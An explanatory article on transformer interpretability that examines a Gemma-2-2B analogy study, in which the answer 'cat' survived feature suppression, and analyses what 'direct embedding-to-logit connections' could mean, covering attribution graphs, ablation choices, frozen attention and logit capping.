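# Direct embedding-to-logit routes around multi-step circuits in language models

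## How a prompt word can influence the next word

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. Nearly all current models are transformers, neural networks built from a stack of similar layers. In a transformer, a word in the prompt can affect the prediction along many routes at once. Some routes pass through a long series of intermediate computations. Others carry the word to the output with very little in between, so that "kitten" raises the score of "cat" more or less directly. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Analogical Reasoning in Gemma-2-2B*, a study of a small open model from Google, Alagbe, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) suppressed the longer chain that seemed to produce one answer, but the model still gave that answer. They invoked such "direct embedding-to-logit connections" to explain this.

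Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out what a trained network computes, tend to explain an answer by tracing a chain of internal steps. If a short route also produces that answer, the chain may be real without being the reason the model gave it.

### From tokens to probabilities

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, gave a small 18-layer model the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", and it answered "basketball" with 65% confidence. The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token enters the model as an embedding, a vector (a long list of numbers) that stands for that token. "Jordan" has the same embedding in a sentence about the river as in one about the athlete, so anything that depends on context has to be added later.

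From then on every position in the prompt has its own running vector, the residual stream. It starts out as the embedding, and every layer adds its output to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out much of this vocabulary, and they stress that the stream does no processing of its own: it is just the sum of the embedding and everything the layers have added so far. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, the vector at one position therefore ends up as

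x = e + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + … + a₂₆ + m₂₆

where e is the embedding, each a is what a layer's attention step added, and each m is what its MLP step added. A contribution from layer 2 is still in the sum at layer 26 unless some later step has cancelled it by adding its negative.

Attention copies information from one position to another. Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel, and each head does two separable things. It computes a pattern, a set of weights over the current and earlier positions that determines where information comes from. It also applies a fixed linear transformation to the information from those positions and adds the result to the stream at the current position. For a given pattern, the copying is linear, so doubling the input doubles the output.

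An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes one position at a time and is nonlinear, so its response to two inputs together can differ from the sum of its responses to each separately. This is how a network can combine "Michael" and "Jordan" to produce information that neither name provides alone.

After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the final vector into logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. The model then converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. As a result, the same change in a logit can produce very different changes in probability. If the other logits stay fixed, raising a token's logit by 2 always multiplies its odds by about 7.4, but this takes a probability of 50% to 88% and one of 99% only to 99.9%. For this reason *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a practical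 guide to experiments on model internals, recommends using at least one measure that is roughly linear in the logits, because most effects add up in logits but not in probabilities.

The model predicts the next token from the logits at the last position only. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out that this is the only position with access to the entire prompt, because each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. In the example, the last token is "of" and "Jordan" is four words earlier, so any effect "Jordan" has on the answer must pass through attention at least once.

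### Many routes at once

Because every step adds to the same stream, a contribution can go through a given step or past it. A single layer therefore has four routes from embedding to output: through attention only, through the MLP only, through both, or past both. Gemma-2-2B has 52 such steps, which gives 2⁵² routes (about 4.5 quadrillion), without counting heads or positions separately. This count has limited meaning because an MLP's output does not split neatly into a share for each input, so the routes through MLPs are not separate quantities that can be listed and added.

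For models without MLPs, the split into paths is exact if one ignores the rescaling of the stream between layers. Elhage and colleagues multiplied out the product of layers in such a model and got a sum in which each term is one path from a token to the output. The shortest path goes directly from the embedding to the unembedding. It moves no information between positions, so it can only reflect which token tends to follow the current one. MLPs make the split inexact, but each layer still adds its output to the stream. Li and Subramani (2026) conclude in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* that any component's output can therefore influence any later component, so connections run between distant layers. Long and short routes operate in the same run of the model, and their effects on a logit add up.

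### Features and attribution graphs

To tell which routes mattered for a given answer, researchers need units they can trace. The neurons inside an MLP work poorly for this because a typical neuron responds to many unrelated things. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) describe the usual remedy, a transcoder, in *circuit-tracer*, a software library that handles Gemma-2-2B and other open models. A transcoder is a trained substitute for an MLP. It takes the MLP's input and approximates its output using a much larger set of units, called transcoder features, nearly all of which are at zero on any given token. An active feature adds its own fixed vector to the output, scaled by its activity, which is never negative. Researchers, or language models they use, name a feature after the texts on which it is most active and the tokens whose scores it raises. These names are guesses, and some are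 much better than others. For Gemma-2-2B, Alagbe and colleagues used a set with 16,384 features per layer.

When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs of their 18-layer model with their largest transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same on only half of the test prompts, which already excluded the easiest ones. To study a single prompt, they therefore add error nodes, each of which supplies whatever the features fail to reproduce in an MLP's output at one layer and position. This makes the outputs match exactly by construction, so the match does not guarantee that the features reach the answer in the way the original model does. Error nodes have no incoming edges and no interpretation, and Hanna and colleagues warn that a graph may miss important mechanisms when much of its flow starts from them.

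An attribution graph maps all this for one prompt. Its nodes are the embeddings, the active features, the error nodes and the logits of the most likely next tokens. Each edge gives the amount that a source node contributes directly to a target node. This amount is the source's activity multiplied by a weight that sums every linear path between the two. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) counts a feature's effect on a logit as direct whether it runs through the residual stream alone or also passes through the copying part of attention. An edge can therefore span twenty layers and connect different positions, as long as it passes through no MLP.

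In a much simplified graph for the Michael Jordan prompt, the tokens "plays" and "sport" lead to features for sport and for "say a sport", which raise the logits of basketball, football and other sports. Separately, features for Michael Jordan and other celebrities lead to features for basketball, which raise the basketball logit and lower the football one. The Michael Jordan features also have edges to the basketball logit that raise it through attention, with no basketball feature in between. These edges still depend on an MLP, because they start from features. A graph can also contain direct routes, which are edges from an embedding to a logit that involve no MLP.

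Two features of the method limit what a graph can show. Full graphs have millions of edges, so researchers prune them. The default settings of Ameisen and colleagues remove about 90% of nodes and lose about 20% of the behaviour explained. The method also holds attention patterns fixed at their values from the original run, so the graph shows what information attention moved between positions but not why. In a prompt that asked for the initials of a made-up "National Digital Analytics Group", the word "National" had almost no influence on the answer according to the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly influenced the attention patterns, which their method does not explain.

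### Two meanings of "multi-hop"

The same made-up group shows why hops in a graph should not be confused with steps in a chain of facts. The prompt had already supplied the N, and the model completed it with "DAG". One path in the graph runs from features for "Analytics" to features for "say _A", then "say DA_", then "say DAG", and then to the logit. The path has four edges, or graph hops, but the model was only spelling an acronym. There could hardly be a chain of facts behind it, because the group does not exist.

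A reasoning hop is one fact or inference in a chain, such as the step from Dallas to Texas on the way to a state capital, and is different from a hop in the graph. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses "2-hop" in the reasoning sense, for questions that lead from a city to its state or country and then to the capital. Whether the middle fact appears as a stage in the graph has to be checked. An automated pipeline found a group of features for it in 97 of 100 prompts. People checked the other three and found that the pipeline had missed such features in two, while the third pruned graph had none. The two kinds of hop therefore often occur together on questions of this type, but neither implies the other.

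Alagbe and colleagues use "multi-hop" in both senses. Their "multi-hop backbone" consists of the features on the strongest paths of a prompt's graph, but elsewhere they distinguish analogy from "multi-hop factual reasoning". When they write that an answer came from outside the multi-hop backbone, they are describing edges in a graph, not claiming that the model skipped a fact.

### What removing a part can show

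A graph is a hypothesis about causes, which researchers usually test by intervening on the model. If they remove a component and the model no longer gives the answer, the component was necessary for that answer under those conditions. A component is sufficient if it alone, or its activity transplanted into a run that would otherwise fail, restores the answer. A component can have one property without the other, and most of the experiments that suppress features test necessity. Removing a component also measures its total effect along every path leading from it, whereas an edge in the graph represents only a direct effect.

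"Removal" covers several operations. Suppose a feature has an activity of 8 on the prompt being studied, an average of 1 over a collection of reference texts, and a value of 3 on a comparison prompt. Zeroing sets it to 0. Mean replacement sets it to 1, which keeps the feature's usual contribution. Replacement with another prompt's value sets it to 3. The choice of that prompt matters a lot, because a random text gives an arbitrary value, while a closely matched prompt, such as one with only the athlete's name changed, keeps most of the context and changes only what is under study. Steering downwards lowers the activity by a chosen amount or factor, and can take it below zero. Ameisen and colleagues multiply it by −1, which gives −8, a value the feature never takes by itself.

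The choice of replacement value can greatly change the result. Zeroing is harsher than using an average because all components share one stream, so a zero in an irrelevant place can push later components outside their normal range of inputs, according to *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024). In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) distinguish deletion, the loss of information that the component carried, from spoofing, the harm done by the replacement value itself, which may make the model treat the prompt as a different one or as something unlike its training data. To isolate deletion, they searched for the constant value that did the least damage. They tested it on GPT-2-small, an early small model from OpenAI, with sentences where the model has to supply the right one of two names. For the median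 component, the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zeroing, 17.7% as much as a value from a random prompt, 33.0% as much as the mean, and 88.9% as much as a value from a matched prompt. Nearly nine tenths of the damage from zeroing a typical component was therefore caused by the zero itself. These results cover whole attention heads and MLPs on one task in one old model, and the proportions may well differ for single features in Gemma-2-2B.

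"Suppression" can also refer to different interventions. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* uses it to mean multiplying by zero, while Alagbe and colleagues steered features at a strength of −20 and called the result a test of necessity. Steering that strongly may do more than remove information, so a failure to answer correctly is weaker evidence that the features are necessary than the phrase "test of necessity" suggests.

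Removing any part of a network reduces its capacity, so Li and Subramani compare the resulting loss of accuracy with the loss from removing a random set of the same size and mix of component types, and count only the excess as necessity. Even a clear excess does not show that the removed parts are specific to the task. Across six tasks and five models, including Gemma-2-2B, removing a task's own set of attention heads and MLPs reduced accuracy on that task hardly more than removing another task's set. The difference was 0.7 percentage points with one method of finding the sets and 5.4 with another. For individual neurons, the differences were 29.4 and 26.8 points. Sparse features in Gemma-2-2B, which are related to transcoder features, behaved much like neurons. Experiments on features are therefore better suited to finding task-specific components than experiments on whole layers.

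If removing a part of the model leaves the answer unchanged, the result is no easier to interpret. The part can contribute to a logit on every ordinary run even though the remaining routes are enough to keep the same token on top without it.

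## The analogy that survived suppression in Gemma-2-2B

Alagbe and colleagues wanted to know whether Gemma-2-2B completes different kinds of analogy with the same internal features, and whether those features work in stages. They suppressed or boosted features in 159 runs of the model. They were not looking for short routes, but in one of those runs "cat" survived suppression, the exception in a table of seven prompts.

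### Prompts and features

The five main prompts all have the form "A is to B as C is to". In three of them, the correct answer is a country: "Paris is to France as Berlin is to", and the same prompt with Rome or Tokyo in place of Berlin. The other two are "Doctor is to hospital as teacher is to", which the model completes with "school", and "Fish is to water as bird is to", which it completes with "air". Two more prompts, labeled "Cairo→Kenya" and "Puppy→cat", came from a larger set of 30. They served as a cross-check and went through only some of the tests.

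The features came from a public set of transcoders that Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe in *Gemma Scope* (2024). Alagbe and colleagues call the set "cross-layer", which means that each feature can write to many later layers, but Neuronpedia, the online platform where they generated their graphs and ran their tests, lists it as "Per Layer Transcoders". The distinction affects how long a chain looks, because a per-layer feature writes only at its own layer. Information that persists through ten layers can therefore show up as a string of similar features, where a cross-layer transcoder might use only one.

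Across the five main graphs, 180 features occur in all of them and 510 occur in at least three. Some have apt labels, such as "analogies" in layer 5 and "analogies or comparisons" in layer 8. The paper proposes a three-phase account based on the features' labels and layers. In this account, features in the earliest layers respond to the template's wording, those in layers 5 to 9 respond to the presence of an analogy, and those in layers 10 to 13 combine the relation with the subject matter. The remaining layers then retrieve the answer and prepare the output.

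Alagbe and colleagues disclose in their supplementary material that the AI coding agent Claude Code ran the first session and wrote the initial report, which they later refined into the paper. The study is part of a wider project that uses such agents to mine attribution graphs. The project's plan, Krampis's *AutoCircuit*, calls for people to confirm some of the agents' circuits by hand, but Alagbe and colleagues do not mention such a check in their paper.

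### From a graph to a backbone

A pruned graph for one of the main prompts has between 905 and 1,071 nodes and between 22,414 and 38,741 edges. To reduce this to a handful of features, the authors used the same procedure for every prompt:

1. Start at the logit of the answer, follow the incoming edge with the highest weight back to its source, and repeat from there. Trace the top five paths in this way.
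2. Start at the embeddings with the most influence and trace the top five paths forward.
3. Keep every transcoder feature that lies on at least one of the ten paths.

The features that remain are the backbone. The backward walk greedily takes the strongest edge at each step, so it can miss a group of weaker edges that together matter more.

The third step matters for the puppy case because it keeps only transcoder features. If the strongest edge into the "cat" logit comes straight from the embedding of "kitten", the backward walk ends after one step and that path adds nothing to the backbone. A prompt with strong direct edges would therefore tend to have a small backbone, and suppressing that backbone would leave the direct edges untouched. The puppy prompt's backbone was unusually small, with four features against nine or ten for the others, but ten paths that shared most of their features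 would also produce a count that low.

The backbones are also very late in the model. The paper's feature lists for the five main backbones have 49 entries in total, and all but one are in layers 16 to 25. The exception is a layer-0 feature on the teacher prompt. None of these backbones include the analogy features from layers 5 to 9, and the control runs used two of those features as examples of non-backbone features. So what the paper calls the backbone is roughly the last part of the computation, and suppressing it does not switch off the earlier stages. If the four puppy features are similarly late, the model still had its analogy features when it answered "cat".

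### What the suppression did to a feature

The authors suppressed features with Neuronpedia's steering tool, at a strength of −20 and with a multiplier of 4. According to Neuronpedia's *Steering*, the default method adds the strength times the feature's vector to the model's activations, and the multiplier scales the strength. If d is the feature's vector, each suppressed feature therefore changes the activations from x to

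x − 80d

whatever the feature's activity was beforehand. Lieberum and colleagues kept these vectors at length one in training, so the 80 can be compared directly with a feature's activity.

Suppression in the study meant a push of −80, which was far more than enough to remove some features and much too little to remove others. The shared features in layer 0 have typical activities between 1.5 and 6.4. For a feature at 5, the push has the same effect on the activations as setting it to −75, which no ordinary text could do. One layer-25 feature had an activity of 265.2 on the Rome prompt, so the same push leaves it with the equivalent of 185, about 70% of its normal contribution. It is impossible to say which happened for the puppy prompt, because the paper does not list the four features or their activities.

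### Seven backbones

The tables in the paper account for 157 of the 159 runs. In 62 of them the authors suppressed a single backbone feature, and in 7 they suppressed a whole backbone at once. Another 65 runs targeted features that recur across prompts, 45 of them singly and 20 in groups. In 11 runs they boosted a feature on an altered prompt, and 12 were controls with a feature from outside the backbone. (The text gives 13 controls.)

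These are the results for whole backbones, together with the number of features that changed the answer when suppressed alone:

| Prompt | Probability of the answer | Features in backbone | Changed the answer alone | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin | 0.973 | 9 | 1 | Germany. It is the | of of of of of |
| Rome | 0.974 | 10 | 4 | Italy. It is the | pleaſure pleaſure plea |
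| Tokyo | 0.990 | 10 | 3 | Japan. It is the | country country count |
| Teacher | 0.486 | 10 | 3 | school. The doc | 1111 |
| Bird | 0.117 | 10 | 8 | air. The fish | (line break) The the the |
| Cairo→Kenya | 0.963 | 9 | 2 | Kenya. It is the | (blank space) |
| Puppy→cat | 0.756 | 4 | 0 | cat. I' | cat. I think |

The six failures are less informative than they look, because each of those backbones contained at least one feature whose suppression alone was enough to break the answer. Suppressing them all together would be expected to break it too. The outputs are mostly incoherent. Alagbe and colleagues interpret the repeated "country" as a sign that the prompt still evokes the right category but the backbone is needed to select the particular country. That may be true for Tokyo, but "1111" and a string of "pleasure" in eighteenth-century spelling look more like the output of a model pushed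 far outside its normal range, the kind of damage that Li and Janson call spoofing.

The controls do not rule this out. In 11 of the 12 listed, suppressing one very active feature from outside the backbone did not change the answer. But nobody suppressed nine or ten such features at once, which is the right comparison for the whole-backbone runs.

The single-feature runs also cast doubt on how the backbone was chosen. On the Berlin prompt, suppressing the feature with the largest edge weight, 198, did not change the answer. The only feature whose suppression broke the answer had an edge weight of −2.09. The authors conclude that attribution weight does not predict causal necessity, yet their procedure uses it to pick the features.

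Confidence does not explain why "cat" survived suppression. Its probability of 0.756 gives odds of about 3 to 1 against all other tokens combined, a margin of 1.1 on the logit scale. "Kenya", at 0.963, had a margin of about 3.3 and "Japan" one of about 4.6, yet both collapsed. The puppy prompt also fits poorly with the paper's generalisation that less confident answers depend on more individually necessary features, because its answer is less confident than that of any capital prompt but depends on no such feature. The trend rests largely on the bird prompt, where "air" had only a slight lead before suppression.

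The paper reports the words the model produced after suppression but not their probabilities, so "cat" may have dropped from 0.756 to a much lower probability and still have come first. The continuation did change, from "I" with an apostrophe to "I think". This suggests that the suppression had some effect, although random sampling could produce the same difference, and the paper gives no sampling temperature.

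### How the other analogies failed

Suppressing the recurring features in groups produced errors that were easier to interpret. When the authors suppressed four analogy features together (two in layer 5, one in layer 8 and one in layer 9), the model answered "France" to all three capital prompts. The authors take this as direct causal evidence that the four features carry the relation over from the first pair to the second. On this reading, the model could still link Paris to France but could no longer apply the same relation to Berlin.

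"France" is a sensible wrong answer, which supports this reading. The other two prompts fit it less well, because the matching errors would be "hospital" for the teacher and "water" for the bird, but the model answered "be" and "fish". "France" also appears in its own prompt, so a model that could no longer do the task might simply repeat it. Here too, there was no control with four other features from the same layers.

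Suppressing a single feature in layer 0, labelled "the word 'to'", had a different effect. The model completed the capital prompts with the city it had just read: "Berlin", "Rome" or "Tokyo". On the bird prompt it answered "water", while "school" was unaffected. The paper attributes this to the model falling back on the most recently mentioned entity when it cannot parse the template. Because this feature is only weakly active, a push of −80 is extreme, so the result shows that the disturbance matters but not that the feature's ordinary contribution does. Suppressing five template features together produced empty outputs on the capital prompts and "to" on the other two.

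By contrast, suppressing the layer-5 feature labelled "analogies" alone never changed an answer. The paper concludes that such features are redundant individually and necessary only as a group. The same could hold for the puppy prompt. If "cat" depends on the analogy features as "Germany" seems to, suppressing all four should turn it into "dog", the answer from the first pair. That test was not run, and the summary table has a dash in place of a result.

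### The wording of the surviving prompt

The paper does not give the text of the puppy prompt, and the supplementary material lists only the five main prompts. For a related test, the paper describes boosting a feature from the other extra prompt, "Cairo→Kenya", on the altered prompt "Lagos is to Nigeria as Nairobi is to". The original was presumably "Cairo is to Egypt as Nairobi is to", so the label joins the prompt's first word to its answer. By the same pattern, "Puppy→cat" would stand for "Puppy is to dog as kitten is to".

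This wording is a reconstruction. The prompt could also have been "Puppy is to kitten as dog is to", which also begins with "puppy" and ends in "cat", but has "dog" as the cue word. The first version is more natural, and both contain "kitten".

A kitten is a young cat, so the two words are related but not synonyms. A direct route from "kitten" to "cat" would therefore have to raise the score of a word that is not in the prompt, which takes more than copying. Alagbe and colleagues classify the prompt as "semantic role", along with the teacher and bird prompts. The category is loose, since a school is where a teacher works and air is where a bird flies, but a cat is what a kitten grows into.

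### An inference by elimination

The paper's whole case for a direct route is one clause, which describes the puppy answer as "apparently carried by direct embedding-to-logit connections outside the multi-hop backbone".

If the push really did disable the four features, something outside the backbone must have produced the answer. But that leaves nearly everything in the model, since the backbone makes up about 1% of the nodes in the main graphs and the rest include hundreds of other features as well as error nodes. Even a short route might not be direct. Neuronpedia lists a layer-20 feature from the same set of transcoders that raises the scores of "dogs", "dog", "pets", "cats" and "cat". A path from "kitten" through that feature to the "cat" logit would have only two graph hops, but it would pass through an MLP. The feature raises "dog" slightly more than "cat", so it could not make "cat"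 the answer by itself. It is unknown whether the feature was active on the puppy prompt or was one of the four suppressed features.

Only six of the runs in the tables concern this prompt: four steered a single backbone feature, one steered all four together, and one was a control that steered a layer-9 feature labelled "formulas/ratios". None of them intervened on the proposed direct route. The paper lists this as a general limitation, since its experiments steered only transcoder features and did not assess the causal role of attention heads or other components, which are all that a direct route consists of. It suggests experiments on attention heads and the residual stream as future work.

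They also skipped the boosting test for this prompt, though it would have added little. In that test, they raised a backbone feature on an altered prompt and counted a success if the original answer appeared. All five successes came on prompts where that answer is already a natural completion, such as "Germany" after "Madrid is to Spain as Berlin is to".

More seriously, the paper doesn't report the weight of the direct edge from the embedding of "kitten" to the "cat" logit, or how it compared with the contributions of the features. The graph of the puppy prompt would show both, unless pruning had removed the edge. The authors must have generated this graph, because their procedure extracts the backbone from it, but they published the graphs of the five main prompts and not this one.

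## What counts as a direct embedding-to-logit connection

Alagbe and colleagues suggest "direct embedding-to-logit connections" for the puppy prompt without defining them, but the model's structure gives the phrase a precise meaning. Every layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the logit of "cat" is a sum of contributions. Some start from an embedding and reach the logit without passing through any MLP.

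### Splitting a logit into paths

The unembedding matrix holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. Let u(v) be the vector for token v. To get the logit of v, the model divides the final vector x at the last position by a normalising factor s and takes the dot product with u(v), which means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results:

logit(v) = u(v) · x / s

Since x is the sum of an embedding and the outputs of all the attention and MLP steps, the logit splits in the same way:

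logit(v) = [u(v) · e + u(v) · a₁ + u(v) · m₁ + … + u(v) · a₂₆ + u(v) · m₂₆] / s

Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) start from this sum in *Every Component Is a Lookup* when they divide the credit for an answer among a model's components. Finding direct routes also requires breaking the attention terms into their parts.

Suppose a head at the last position gives a weight of α to "kitten". It multiplies the whole stream at "kitten" by its value matrix V and its output matrix O, and adds α times the result to the stream at the last position. But the stream at "kitten" is itself a sum that begins with the embedding of "kitten", so the embedding's share of what the head contributes to the logit is

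α × u(v) · O V e(kitten) / s

The rest of the head's contribution comes from whatever earlier layers had added at "kitten", including their MLPs. A head can therefore write straight to the logits and still deliver mostly information that MLPs computed. If some of that information came from an earlier head, the same expansion gives a chain of two heads, and so on:

| Path | Contribution to the logit of v, before dividing by s | Uses an MLP? |
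|---|---|---|
| Skip path | u(v) · e(to) | No |
| One head | α × u(v) · O V e(kitten) | No |
| Chain of two heads | α₂ × α₁ × u(v) · O₂ V₂ O₁ V₁ e(kitten) | No |
| Any path through an MLP | No fixed product, because MLPs are nonlinear | Yes |

Each extra head in a chain adds one more α, O and V. Ameisen and colleagues make the same distinctions for the influence of one feature on another. They call it residual-direct if it runs through the residual stream alone, attention-direct if attention heads also carry it, and indirect if it passes through other features.

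There are many head paths. In the likelier wording of the puppy prompt, "kitten" comes two words before the final "to". Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers with 8 heads each, so 208 heads could carry "kitten" to the end in one step. There are 62,400 chains of two heads, counting the three positions where the second head can read the first head's output, and more than 10²⁴ chains of all lengths. Most presumably contribute almost nothing.

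### Why the skip path cannot carry "kitten"

The skip path starts at the last position, and an analogy prompt of this form ends in "to". Apart from the factor s, the path's contribution, u(v) · e(to) / s, does not depend on "kitten" or any other earlier word, so it adds the same amount to the "cat" logit on the Berlin prompt as on the puppy prompt. A direct route from the cue word therefore has to pass through attention at least once, and the strictest reading of "embedding-to-logit" cannot explain the puppy answer.

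In Gemma-2-2B, the skip path can do even less than in a model with separate input and output matrices. *Gemma 2* (2024), the technical report by Google DeepMind's Gemma Team, lists the embedding as "tied", meaning the model uses the same matrix for embeddings and unembeddings. *Gemma* (2024), the report on the previous generation, describes this sharing as a way to make the model smaller. The 2B model's 590,118,912 embedding parameters confirm that the matrix is shared, since they are exactly enough for one vector of 2,304 numbers for each of its 256,128 tokens.

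Using the same matrix for embedding and unembedding makes the skip path symmetric. Before the division by s, "Los" and "Angeles" raise each other's logits by the same amount. Word order in real text is not symmetric, so this path cannot by itself store which token tends to follow which. A vector also tends to have its largest dot product with itself, so the skip path should mostly favour repeating the current token, and other parts of the model have to counteract this. This may be why the model produced another "to" on two prompts when Alagbe and colleagues suppressed the template features.

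### A worked example

A head copies "kitten" if O V leaves the direction of the "kitten" embedding roughly unchanged. Because the embedding and unembedding share a matrix, the head then raises each token's logit in proportion to how similar the token's embedding is to that of "kitten".

Suppose a head gives "kitten" 0.6 of its attention, and the similarities are 1.0 for "kitten", 0.7 for "cat" and 0.5 for "dog". These numbers are invented and include the normalisation. The route then contributes 0.60 to "kitten", 0.42 to "cat" and 0.30 to "dog", so by itself it would predict "kitten".

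For "cat" to win, something else has to make up a difference of 0.18, for example by excluding words that are already in the prompt. Suppose a group of transcoder features does this by lowering "kitten" by 0.30:

| | kitten | cat | dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Features | −0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.30 |

The whole "cat" logit now comes from the direct route, but the features still determine the answer, because without them the model would output "kitten". The direct route raises "cat" relative to "dog" but lowers it relative to "kitten". Its contribution to the "cat" logit therefore means little unless compared with its contributions to the alternatives.

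In the experiment, "cat" still ranked highest after Alagbe and colleagues suppressed the backbone. If a copying route was responsible, whatever normally keeps "kitten" below "cat" must also have survived the suppression.

The head might also do more than copy, because O V is a learned transformation that could move "kitten" closer to "cat". With values of 0.4 for "kitten" and 1.0 for "cat", the same attention would contribute 0.24 and 0.60, and the direct route would give the right answer on its own. But the transformation is the same in every context, so this head would raise the logit for "cat" whenever it attended to "kitten", even if the text wasn't an analogy.

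### How an attribution graph adds up direct paths

An attribution graph does not list these paths separately. It has a single edge from the embedding of "kitten" to the "cat" logit. To compute it, the software starts from u(cat) at the last position and works backwards to the embedding. It treats the attention weights and normalising factors as constants, fixed at their values from the original run, and blocks every path through an MLP. What remains of the model is linear, so a single matrix J can represent it:

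edge = u(cat) · J e(kitten)

J is a sum over all the chains of steps from "kitten" to the last position. Each chain takes one step per layer, which either leaves the vector unchanged or multiplies it by a head's α O V. The edge combines all of these chains, more than 10²⁴ of them, in one number, and one backward pass from a logit gives the edges to it from every source in the graph. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* describes the same quantity as a gradient multiplied by the embedding. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which applies the method to a Gemma 3 model, uses the same kind of frozen matrix for edges between features. It replaces the embedding with the source feature's output vector and u(cat) with the target feature's input vector.

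The edge is a net figure, so it can be small even when there are strong direct routes. If one head contributes 0.42 to "cat" and a chain of others contributes −0.40, the edge is only 0.02, and pruning may remove it.

The graph may also lack the "kitten" logit needed for the comparison in the worked example. It includes only the most likely next tokens, and Alagbe and colleagues asked for enough of them to cover 95% of the probability. "Cat" had 75.6% on the puppy prompt, so the graph should contain some alternatives, but it would include "kitten" only if that token ranked high enough. Without it, the graph cannot show whether the direct route favours "cat" over "kitten".

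### What frozen attention leaves out

An attention weight is itself the result of a computation. The head computes a query from the stream at "to" and a key from the stream at "kitten", and their dot product gives a score. The head scores every earlier position this way, then converts the scores into weights that sum to 1. By the middle of the model, both streams contain the outputs of many MLPs.

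Suppose the analogy features in layers 5 to 9 raise the weight that the head in the worked example gives "kitten" from 0.1 to 0.6. Without those features, the direct route would contribute 0.07 to "cat" instead of 0.42. The graph would show the full 0.42 as an edge from the embedding, with nothing connecting that edge to the analogy features.

In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) developed a method for explaining why an attention head attends where it does, and applied it to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Before the softmax, an attention score is a product of the residual streams at two positions. If each stream is a sum of features, the score splits into one term for every pair of features, one from each position. The largest terms show why the head attended where it did. The method explains the scores better than it explains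 the final attention weights, because each weight also depends on the scores of all the other positions.

Kamath and colleagues tested the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The original graph has a strong edge from features for "Sally" to the "Sally" logit, which looks like plain copying. But the heads behind this edge attended to "Sally" partly because of features there that represent the name of an aunt or uncle. The researchers weakened these features only in the attention-score calculations of certain heads, roughly 3 to 10% of the total, which left the information available for copying unchanged. The model then predicted generic names for aunts instead of "Sally", so the direct edge depended on features that were not part of it.

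A direct edge can leave out how the model chose its answer. For a multiple-choice question asking when World War II ended, with 1945 as option B, the graph accounted for the answer with an edge from features for "B" to the "B" logit. Kamath and colleagues found that the relevant heads attended to option B because of "correct answer" features there. They could shift the model's answer by lowering those features on B and raising them on another option.

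Their third example is closer to an analogy, because the answer is related to a word in the prompt but doesn't repeat it. The prompt was the French for "The opposite of 'small' is", and the model answered "grand" (big). A few heads connected features for small with features for large, and they attended partly because of features for "opposite" at the end of the prompt. When Kamath and colleagues inhibited the "opposite" features, the model shifted towards "petit" (small) and its synonyms. A head that turned "kitten" into "cat" could depend on analogy features in the same way.

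The edges in these examples start from features rather than embeddings, but a head applies the same attention weight to everything in the residual stream at a given position, so the point holds for embeddings too. A route can carry an embedding directly to the logits even if its strength depends on MLPs.

For the puppy prompt, this means a direct route and the analogy circuit might not be mutually exclusive. If the four suppressed features are in layers as late as those in the other backbones, the analogy features could still have directed attention to "kitten". Suppression would have left attention to "kitten" unchanged in every head in layers 0 to 15, because suppressing a feature cannot change attention in earlier layers.

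Finding which heads carry a given edge is harder, because the number of possible chains grows exponentially with the number of layers between the edge's ends. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by inserting a set of features after every layer, so that each edge spans only one attention step. But with this method, edges through MLPs are no longer linear and may hold only very close to the prompt under study.

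### Normalisation and capping in Gemma 2

Gemma 2 rescales its vectors more often than the formulas above show. It uses RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned constant. The model does this before and after every attention and MLP step, and once more before the unembedding. A one-head path therefore includes three divisions, applied to the stream at "kitten", the attention step's output, and the final vector. The factor for the attention output depends on all eight heads in the layer, so one head's contribution can shrink just because the other heads produce larger outputs.

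An attribution graph holds these factors fixed, but suppression changes them. Pushing several features by −80 changes the length of the final vector and therefore s. Because s divides every contribution equally, it cannot by itself change which token has the highest logit, but it can widen or narrow the gaps between logits and so change the probabilities. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that fixed normalisation is one reason their graph-based model poorly predicts the size of an intervention's effects after many layers.

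Normalisation also tends to weaken direct routes in deep models. In many language models, including the 18-layer one that Ameisen and colleagues studied, the norm of the residual stream grows roughly exponentially from layer to layer. A token's embedding therefore makes up a shrinking share of the stream unless later layers amplify that embedding. If the same is true of Gemma-2-2B, the embedding of "kitten" is only a small part of a late head's input at that position.

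After the unembedding, Gemma 2 passes each logit through a soft cap:

capped logit = 30 × tanh(raw logit / 30)

The cap keeps every logit between −30 and 30. It preserves the tokens' ranking but moves large logits closer together. For example, raw logits of 12 and 9 become 11.40 and 8.74, a gap of 2.66, while 42 and 39 become 26.56 and 25.85, a gap of 0.71. The same direct contribution of 3 can therefore change the odds by very different amounts, depending on how high the raw logits already are.

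Lieberum and colleagues point out that the cap also makes a common simplification invalid for Gemma 2. In most models, adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the output probabilities, so researchers often subtract the average unembedding vector and measure only how far a component raises a token above the average. Chen and colleagues do this for GPT-2-small and similar models. In Gemma 2, the same addition can change the probabilities, as in the example, where adding 30 to both logits reduced the gap between them. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) tested how well a linear approximation describes the final step from internal vector to output in several models. Gemma 2 differed from the others, and removing the cap eliminated most of the difference.

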